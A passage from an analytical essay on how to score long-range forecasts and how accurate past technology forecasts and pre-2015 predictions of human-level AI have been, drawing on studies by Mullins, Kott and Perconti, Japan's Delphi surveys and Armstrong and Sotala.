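If the machine arrives in 2027, her last statement will come true three years before its deadline, but counting it immediately would be a mistake. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) explain why in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and a second forecaster is certain that all of them will. By the end of 2026, forty-five have happened. On those alone, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.09 and the certain one a perfect 0. After 2030, when seventy have happened, the calibrated forecaster scores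 0.21 on all hundred and the certain one 0.30. Counting early successes while leaving out pending events rewards forecasters for being certain that everything will happen.

Kvamme and Borgan ran into this problem while predicting when customers of the music-streaming service KKBox would cancel. One of their models left out customers whose records ended too early, which biased it towards predicting cancellations. Under a common version of the Brier score, it still scored better than a sounder model at the longer time spans. They solve this by scoring a prediction for a given date only in cases where the records run to that date, whether or not the event happened before then. With that change, the sounder model scored better.

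A technology forecast that says "by 2030" should enter the record only after 2030, even if the event happens sooner. The same rule works for coverage if the scorer counts each range only after its last year has passed. However, this keeps long ranges out of the record for decades, which can bias the record as a whole.

### Better than what?

A mean interval score of 45 could be excellent for fifty-year forecasts and terrible for five-year ones. To interpret it, a scorer needs a null model, which is a simple rule that makes forecasts without knowledge of the particular case. An obvious one for time series is to repeat the last observed value. *Prediction in Projection* (2015) divides a method's error by that rule's error, so a ratio below 1 means the method beats the rule. Invention dates have no last value to repeat, so a scorer has to build a null model some other way.

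Mullins modeled a random guess by picking a horizon between 1 and 36 years and treating the event as equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. With the 30% allowance, the success window averages about 12 years, so the guess succeeds about 21% of the time. The success rate is 8% with a 10% allowance and 33% with a 50% allowance. The length of the period matters just as much. By the same arithmetic, the guess would succeed about 30% of the time with a 40-year period and about 12% with a 100-year period. Mullins got 59 years by adding the longest horizon in the data to the largest error left after removing outliers, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

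Mullins's test also assumed that forecasters did at least as well as the guesser, and looked for evidence against that. One forecasting method passed with a success rate of 17%, below the guesser's 21%, because the shortfall could have been due to chance. A test meant to show that forecasters have skill should start by assuming that they do no better than the guesser.

Medical statisticians can build a null model from the survival times of past patients. Haider and colleagues show a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of a group still alive at each point in time, for 128 people with advanced stomach cancer. About 95% survived at least 2 months, half survived 11 months and 5% survived 51 months. Someone who knows only the diagnosis could therefore give every patient a 90% interval of 2 to 51 months. A forecaster who knows more about a patient should do better. For example, a model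 that used the patients' ages and blood tests predicted a median survival of 20.2 months for one patient and 2.6 months for another, and both died close to those times.

A similar curve for inventions would include the ones that people are still waiting for. Suppose engineers proposed six machines in different years. Three arrived, after 8, 15 and 24 years, and three still haven't arrived after 12, 20 and 26 years. Five of the six, or 83%, hadn't arrived after year 8. The machine with only 12 years of history then drops out, leaving four under observation at year 15. One of those four arrives, so the estimated share yet to arrive falls by a quarter, to 62.5%. At year 24 only two are left and one arrives, which halves the estimate to 31%. Someone who looked only at the three successes would conclude that every machine arrives within 24 years.

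The hard part is choosing which inventions belong in the group. A list of famous inventions leaves out the ones that never worked, so it would make the null model too optimistic.

### Years or proportions?

An error of five years is large for a forecast five years ahead but small for one forty years ahead. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for distant forecasts tend to vary more and can dominate an average. One solution is to measure errors on the logarithm of the years ahead, so that the error depends on the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. An event that takes ten years instead of five then has the same error as one that takes eighty instead of forty. Haider and colleagues include a logarithmic measure because a three-month error matters much more for a patient who lives one month than for one who lives 120.

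The interval score also works on a logarithmic scale. The scorer converts both ends of the range and the outcome to logarithms of years since the forecast. The score stays proper because the percentiles convert in the same way. The engineer made her forecast in 2000, so her range runs from 10 to 30 years ahead and her colleague's from 5 to 45.

| Machine arrives in | Engineer, in years | Colleague, in years | Engineer, log scale | Colleague, log scale |
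|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 40 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 2033 | 50 | 40 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 2036 | 80 | 40 | 2.92 | 2.20 |

If the machine arrives in 2033, the engineer loses when forecasts are scored in years but wins when they are scored on the log scale. Such reversals also happen with real forecasts. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* reports that the ranking of models forecasting COVID-19 in Europe changed noticeably when the scores used logarithms.

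The log scale also gives a more sensible midpoint. On this scale, the midpoint between 10 and 30 years is about 17 years, or 2017, which is closer to the engineer's median of 2018 than the ordinary midpoint of 2020 is.

On a log scale, a range that starts on the day of the forecast is infinitely wide, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The scorer therefore has to choose an earliest date, such as one year ahead, and that choice affects the score. A log scale also makes little sense for someone deciding when to build a factory, since a five-year delay costs the same however long ago the forecast was made. It is more useful for comparing the skill of forecasters who predicted different lengths of time ahead.

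### How wording changes the score

Armstrong had to decide whether to read phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" as a range or an end date. A 1970 prediction of "within thirty years" becomes 1985 under the midpoint rule if it is read as a range, and 2000 if it is read as an end date.

Mullins wrote a lexicon to make such decisions consistent. "Soon" means one to five years, "long term" means 11 to 25, and a statement that something "could" happen doesn't count as a forecast. "Within thirty years" is a range that starts on the day of the forecast, while "by the year 2000" is a single date with the 30% allowance. In a forecast made in 1970, the two phrases mean the same thing, but the rules score them differently. If the event happens in 1988, "within thirty years" succeeds and "by the year 2000" fails, because the allowance only starts in 1991. If it happens in 2005,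 the results are reversed, and "by the year 2000" succeeds even though the deadline has passed.

A lexicon can't settle what the forecaster was predicting. Mullins checked a 1964 forecast that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, so the researchers suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. They graded how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 41% of the 435 they could check needed a moderate amount or more.

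When sources gave slightly different dates for an event, Mullins took the average. Near the end of a range, a difference of a year or two can turn a hit into a miss, while the interval score at the 80% level changes by only 10 points a year. Larger disagreements can change both results substantially. If one judge accepts a laundry machine that folds only towels, which arrives in 2024, and another requires one that can fold fitted sheets, which arrives in 2036, the engineer's range scores 20 with the first judge and 80 with the second.

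## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Success rates for long-range technology forecasts vary widely. Mullins found that about one in six of the forecasts in RAND's 1964 report had succeeded. Reviewers report success rates of about 70% for Japan's national technology surveys and 76% for American forecasts of military technology, but they judged the forecasts by much easier rules than Mullins did. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and they suggest that forecasters did best on computing and that extending a past trend often works better than asking experts.

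### Why success rates run from 14% to 76%

Mullins took forecasts from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000, which Open Philanthropy had chosen partly for their rigour. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins could establish the outcome of 435 of the 761 forecasts that were precise enough to check. Mullins's scoring rule allows a forecast of a single date to be off by up to 30% of the forecast horizon. Under this rule, 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of the 128 about technology. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%.

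*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same analysts, applied the 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts. Forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer-range forecasts succeeded 14% of the time.

The 76% figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, two managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from works published between 1991 and 2000. The works included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

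Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if anyone in any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and the first one appeared in 1999. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but Mullins would count it as a failure because the 30% rule requires the robot to arrive between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti's 76% also measures something different from the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, though Kott and Perconti contrast the two figures.

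They also affected the result by leaving out vague statements and by turning "it is possible, if research goes well" into a flat assertion. The scientists judged the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so a few that they marked as failures may have come true in time. Some forecasts in the pool nearly contradicted each other. One author expected no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020, while others predicted both on aircraft, so somebody was almost certain to be right. The 76% is a pooled score, so it may not match any one forecaster's record.

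The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who named 100 innovations they thought "very likely" before the century ended. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% passed, with an average rating of at least "Okay". The experts agreed on clear forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and disagreed on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book, including some about population and the labour force, and 12 succeeded.

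Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, covers the largest collection, five Japanese national surveys, and reports that about 70% of their topics had happened at least in part.

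| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | event within the stated range, or within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300, technology only | event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, military technology for 2020 | technology exists by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |
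| Albright | 100, innovations by 2000 | average expert rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | fulfilled or being fulfilled | under 50% |
| Yokoo | topics in five surveys, 1971–1992 | at least partly realised by 2009 | about 70% |

### What Japan's surveys measured

Japan has run a Delphi study of future technology about every five years since 1971. The first five surveys covered between 644 and 1,149 topics each, and drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. For each topic, the surveys recorded the panel's median date and its quartile range, so they contain thousands of date ranges to score. Yokoo explains that the reviewers didn't compare predicted and actual years because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. The 70% figure therefore includes topics that arrived decades late.

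It also depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所, 2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the position about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
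| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

A forecast can count as "partly realised" even when very little of it has happened. The 1992 panel expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes to arrive in 2017, and the reviewers judged it partly realised by the end of 2009. They gave the same rating to space tourism and to technology for synthesising artificial cells.

The questions changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% may not reflect a decline in skill alone. Short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also included more topics about whether scientists would understand something or whether a technology would be in wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions as well as engineering, and reviewers often marked such topics as partly realised.

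A later review, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), assessed 1,596 topics. They came from the sixth and seventh surveys and from those topics in the fifth that earlier reviewers had judged unrealised. The realisation rate was again about 70%. More topics become fully realised as the years pass, but Yokoo found that the share with no success stays near 30%, because those topics are too hard or no longer matter to anyone.

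For some topics, the forecast date moves later with each survey. The 1977 panel expected doctors to be able to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. The 1982 survey asked about a similar goal in two fields, which gave dates of 1999 and 2003. The dates were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In every survey, the goal was at least fifteen years away.

Other topics came much sooner than the panel expected. Experts answering the sixth survey expected cloning livestock from body cells to become possible in 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The 1992 panel placed 46 topics in the life sciences after 2010, and reviewers judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo concludes that a panel's median can hide the few experts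 who foresee a breakthrough.

### Early, late and far ahead

In Mullins's data, the success rate barely changed with the forecast horizon. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for eleven to twenty years and 36% for more than twenty. But the 30% rule gives distant forecasts a wider success window. The window for a single-date forecast is seven years at a horizon of ten years and nineteen years at a horizon of thirty. Errors could therefore have grown in proportion to the horizon without lowering the success rate.

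That doesn't explain why Fye and colleagues found such a sharp drop beyond ten years, since they used the same allowance. The most likely explanation is that the two studies drew on different documents, in which case neither success rate applies to long-range forecasts in general. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, but that doesn't account for the difference, because forecasts of eleven to twenty years still succeeded more than twice as often in Mullins's study. Mullins also included subjects other than technology, but the technology forecasts did slightly better than average.

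Both studies report that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too soon. But the comparison covers only events that had happened, 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, so it doesn't disprove the common belief that futurists are too optimistic. Some of the other 187 forecasts were figures for a given year, such as a growth rate, for which "late" means little. Others were for inventions that still hadn't arrived by the review in 2018, all of which were later than predicted.

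The review date also matters for the rest. If someone forecast in 1967 that an event would come in 2000, Mullins could have recorded the event as up to 33 years early but no more than 18 years late. Mullins also removed twelve forecasts with extreme errors before the analysis. Nine were for events that came early, including five that, like the bazooka, seemed to predate the forecast. The data support the narrower claim that when a predicted event did happen, it was about as likely to be early as late.

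### Forecasts about computing did best

Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap worldwide communication. The worst included human hibernation for months and mining with nuclear explosives.

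Kott and Perconti found a similar split in military technology. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensing scored 0.95, while weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. In Japan, a high share of information and communication technology topics were fully realised, while transport and energy had low realisation rates. These studies used different rules and judges, so their agreement is better evidence than the overall success rate of any one of them.

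Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities were rising. A forecaster could extend those trends and ask what people would do with cheaper machines. This explanation fits computing power better than it fits advances in software. The 1992 Japanese panel expected that by 2009 developers would be able to write large, error-free programs quickly. That forecast failed, which reviewers attributed to technical difficulty.

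Forecasters were also better at predicting what networks would do than which technology they would use. In 1971 the Japanese panel expected a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and such services arrived with the internet. In 1992 another panel expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004. Reviewers marked that forecast unrealised because another technology had taken its place. About 30% of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys had the same cause.

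None of this shows that computing forecasters were more skilful. Some of their predictions may have seemed obvious at the time, and nobody asked ordinary engineers in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were.

### Do trends beat experts?

In Mullins's study, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models 38%, those from scenarios 30%, and those from expert opinion 16%.

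These results are weak evidence that planners should trust trends over experts, because both categories depend heavily on single reports. RAND's 1964 report supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts, so the result for "expert opinion" is essentially the result for that report. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the trend forecasts, 19 of which were correct. Without those 28, the success rate for trend analysis falls to about 37%, much the same as for models.

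Forecasters also applied the methods to different subjects. Apart from NASA's, most of the trend forecasts came from United Nations reports on population and farming, where analysts had years of figures to extend. The RAND panels had no series of past values for questions such as when "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses would be available. Urban population was probably easier to forecast, whatever the method. Mullins tried to predict accuracy from combinations of method, subject, horizon and other attributes, and found no model that worked.

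Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Wise's findings also count against experts, because general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. A fairer test would compare experts' forecasts with trend extrapolations of the same quantities, both given as ranges with a stated probability.

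### Forecasts with stated probabilities

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran that test on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They gathered ranges that experts had given for future costs and produced other ranges from models that extended past data. Some models assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's law, and others that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as in Wright's law. They then compared both sets of ranges with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

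The ranges were 90% intervals. CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, reports in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The team calls for better ways of questioning experts to reduce overconfidence. In the team's forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

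The comparison covers only six technologies, and their costs are related because government policy and growing markets affected all of them. Some expert ranges also contained the actual cost. The team therefore doesn't claim that models will beat experts for most technologies. Both the models and the experts underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, with medians above the actual cost.

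The models' advantage may come partly from how they set the width of a range. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the cost of a technology as a random walk. Each year the cost changes by its average past percentage, plus a random shock. In a simple version with independent shocks, suppose that a forecaster has *m* years of past data, that the shocks to the logarithm of cost have standard deviation σ, and that the forecast looks τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

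σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets accounts for future shocks, and the τ²/*m* accounts for uncertainty about the trend, because an error in the yearly rate adds up over time. Suppose a part costs $1, its cost has fallen by 10% a year for twenty years, and σ is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 35 cents, and the 80% interval runs from about 17 to 73 cents. An interval based on the past data has to be this wide, with its top more than four times its bottom, though an expert might hesitate to give such a wide range.

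The full method in *How predictable is technological progress?* allows shocks in neighbouring years to be related, and its formula for the errors worked well on many technologies. A forecaster can use the resulting distribution of future costs to find the chance that a technology will cost less than a rival by a given year, which gives a forecast with a date. But the method needs a history of costs, so it can't predict when someone will build a technology that doesn't exist yet.

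Experts may still be useful for new technologies if forecasters ask them different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. From the answers and the record of similar technologies, they inferred how fast its cost would fall. When they applied the method to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This result is promising, but they ran the test after the costs were known.

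Kahn and Wiener's list can join this group because Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers a probability from two passages in their book. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those estimates. They then listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and described them as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the 100 likelier innovations should each have had a probability above 83%.

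The 100 forecasts, treated as intervals from 1967 to 2000, had a nominal level of at least 83% and coverage of about 45%. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading of "great likelihood" as something like 65–90%. Coverage is too low even for 65%, although the forecasts weren't independent and the experts' ratings were partly a matter of taste. This gap is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than a low success rate alone, because it uses what the forecasters wrote about their own confidence.

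### Why graders disagree about futurists

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and many more for 2019. He later graded the 2009 predictions himself and marked 78% entirely correct and almost none wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who had compared predictions of human-level AI, asked volunteers to grade them, and the volunteers rated fewer than half as true or even weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half the predictions false.

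Some of that gap comes from the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Most text wasn't dictated by then, but speech recognition was on sale and worked fairly well, so a generous grader might give some credit while a strict one would mark the prediction wrong. Kurzweil also had an obvious interest in a high score. Other futurists who have scored their own or their colleagues' forecasts report that about two-thirds were right.

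Independent graders disagree too. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke had done reasonably well and Heinlein badly, and saw no reason in the record to give up on long-range forecasting. Later that year the software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher. Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy below 10% and thought Arb had scored loosely worded predictions too generously.

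Graders can agree about every fact and still disagree about how good a futurist was. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 30 were clearly wrong and 40 were too vague to settle. A grader who drops the vague ones gives a score of 50%, one who counts them as failures gives 30%, and one who counts them as successes gives 70%. If ten of the clear successes described things that were already happening, a grader who wants evidence of foresight would drop those as well.

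They also disagree about what the record implies for today's forecasters. Some expect today's forecasters to do better than novelists because they survey hundreds of researchers and spend thousands of hours on their reports. Sceptics reply that report writers care about looking respectable, which could distort their judgement more than the wish to entertain distorted a novelist's. The scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein can't settle this, since none of the three worked the way today's forecasters do.

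### What explicit ranges would fix

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study hoping to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but decided in 2019 that very little can be learned from such studies. He gave seven reasons. The forecasts are often vague, the facts needed to check them can be hard to find, and forecasters seldom state their confidence. There is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with, and forecasters have little incentive to be accurate. The studies can't show what caused a forecast to succeed, and the forecasts they cover may have little in common with the ones a grantmaker needs.

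A range with a stated probability removes the problem of unstated confidence. A range alone removes only part of it, because the scorer still has to choose the nominal level. Neither kind of range clarifies what would count as the event. For example, a 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count.

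Ranges would help a little with missing facts. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. If the forecast had been a range that included both figures or excluded both, the disagreement wouldn't have mattered.

Ranges would help more with the baseline. A scorer can compare a forecaster's ranges with those of a simple rule, using a score that accounts for width, and see whether the forecaster did better. Someone still has to choose the rule, and Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the random guesses used in Mullins's study or in the one by Fye and colleagues. Forecasts that choose between fixed options have a more natural baseline. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care that listed nine developments as likely to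 happen and nine as unlikely. After thirty years, thirteen of the eighteen forecasts were right. Someone tossing coins would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

A proper score would reward honest ranges only if forecasters expected somebody to use it. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most famous long-range studies, or with their funders, ever went back to score them. Japan is a partial exception, since reviewers there have returned to the old surveys several times. Ranges would not address the last two of Muehlhauser's reasons. Researchers would have to assign forecasters to methods at random to find out which methods work, and they would have to study the kind of forecasts grantmakers make to learn about those.

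Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to avoiding these problems. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on political and economic questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. People often cite his results, published in 2005, as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy only moved towards chance, and by less than he had assumed. By 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

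In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. On the questions where specialists had no advantage, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly and rarely, so a forecaster could do well by giving low probabilities to change. Assuming that nothing will happen helps much less in predicting when something will be invented.

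## What happened to predictions of human-level AI made before 2015?

The best-known early predictions put human-level AI between the 1970s and 2004, and they were wrong by any reasonable definition. Most predictions from the 1990s onwards are still open, and a few could already be right, depending on what counts as human-level AI. A 1972 poll of computer scientists has held up much better than the famous quotations from the same period.

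### The database and its findings

Many claims about the overall record of these predictions are based on a database that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. It contained 257 predictions, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of those 95 to experts and 33 to non-experts.

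The predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but they clustered slightly. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates resembled non-experts' and that recent predictions probably shared the errors of the failed ones. They also mention a cynical explanation for the clustering, which is that researchers choose dates about twenty years away because these are close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers.

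Another popular theory is that people who study AI expect it to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions by estimating when each predictor would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about nine would have fallen within five years of it.

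The law also implies that older people should expect a shorter wait. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database with 65 predictions, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait. That is practically zero, so the database shows no general tendency of this kind, though individual examples exist. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, wrote in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

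### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts relied on a misread column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet didn't record whether a predictor was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, using eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for 33, which matches Armstrong and Sotala's counts of experts and non-experts. They agreed they had made a mistake.

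"Expert authority" seems to have covered predictions by experts who relied on intuition and by non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The non-experts included the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and the experts included Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about robots for *Life* magazine.

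The correction removes the finding that experts' predicted dates look like everyone else's. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated that finding before the correction. The correction doesn't show that experts predict better. Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted experts' predictions about AI because experts get no quick feedback on them, and the correction doesn't affect that argument.

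Armstrong sent Grace a replacement analysis that sorts the predictors by what they do:

| Predictors | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, although some are tiny. People who worked specifically on AGI were about as optimistic as futurists, and outsiders were the most pessimistic. AI Impacts found a similar gap in predictions made since 2000, with median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the enthusiasts will have been closer, which would be evidence against discounting predictions because of the forecaster's enthusiasm.

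The argument from failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. In a simplified version, three people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, one says human-level AI is ten years away, one says twenty and one says thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures even though people's habits never changed. So if the failures resemble the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, predictors' habits must have changed, and the resemblance is poor evidence that recent predictors share the old bias.

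In the cleaned data, people writing before and after 2000 expected human-level AI about equally far in the future, with any differences small enough to be chance. But all six predictions from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. So the earliest public predictions seem to have been unusually optimistic.

### What the forecasters wrote

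Several of the most famous forecasters gave a range or some sign of their confidence, but reducing every prediction to a single year hid this. Some of the original predictions that Muehlhauser (2016) found are less rash than their reputation suggests.

The earliest prediction is by the mathematician Alan Turing. He proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person in writing and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in "about fifty years' time" computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The 70% describes how well the machine would play, not how sure Turing was. People often shorten this to a prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2000, although he only expected it to fool interrogators about three times in ten. In a 1952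 radio discussion quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a harder version of the game, with no questions barred.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces a speech in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

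In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date the remark to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, including manual work on rough ground and services that depend on meeting people face to face. The remark is therefore not as clear a forecast of human-level AI as it sounds.

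I. J. Good changed his predicted date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves more room for a late arrival than an early one. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. He gave a margin of error for the cost, about $50 million to $5 billion, but none for the year. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he gave a range of 1984 to 2004.

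Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced" that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty to thirty years, his deadline was between 1987 and 1997. In a far more notorious quotation, from Darrach's 1970 article in *Life*, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and others in the field accused Darrach of inventing quotations. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Turing "Ronald". The quotation shouldn't count against Minsky, though it has probably contributed as much as any real forecast to early AI researchers' reputation for hype.

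John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a journalist in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". This could be a joke, or a way of refusing to answer. The range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the midpoint rule gives 2229, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 50 years, or 2027. Either year would misrepresent McCarthy, whose answer mainly shows that he thought nobody could know. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was similarly uncertain in 1960. He cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do serious military thinking alone by about 1980, which would leave 15 years in which people and computers worked as partners. But he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

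Predictions became rare after that. In the collection, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men based their predictions on when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power if hardware trends continued.

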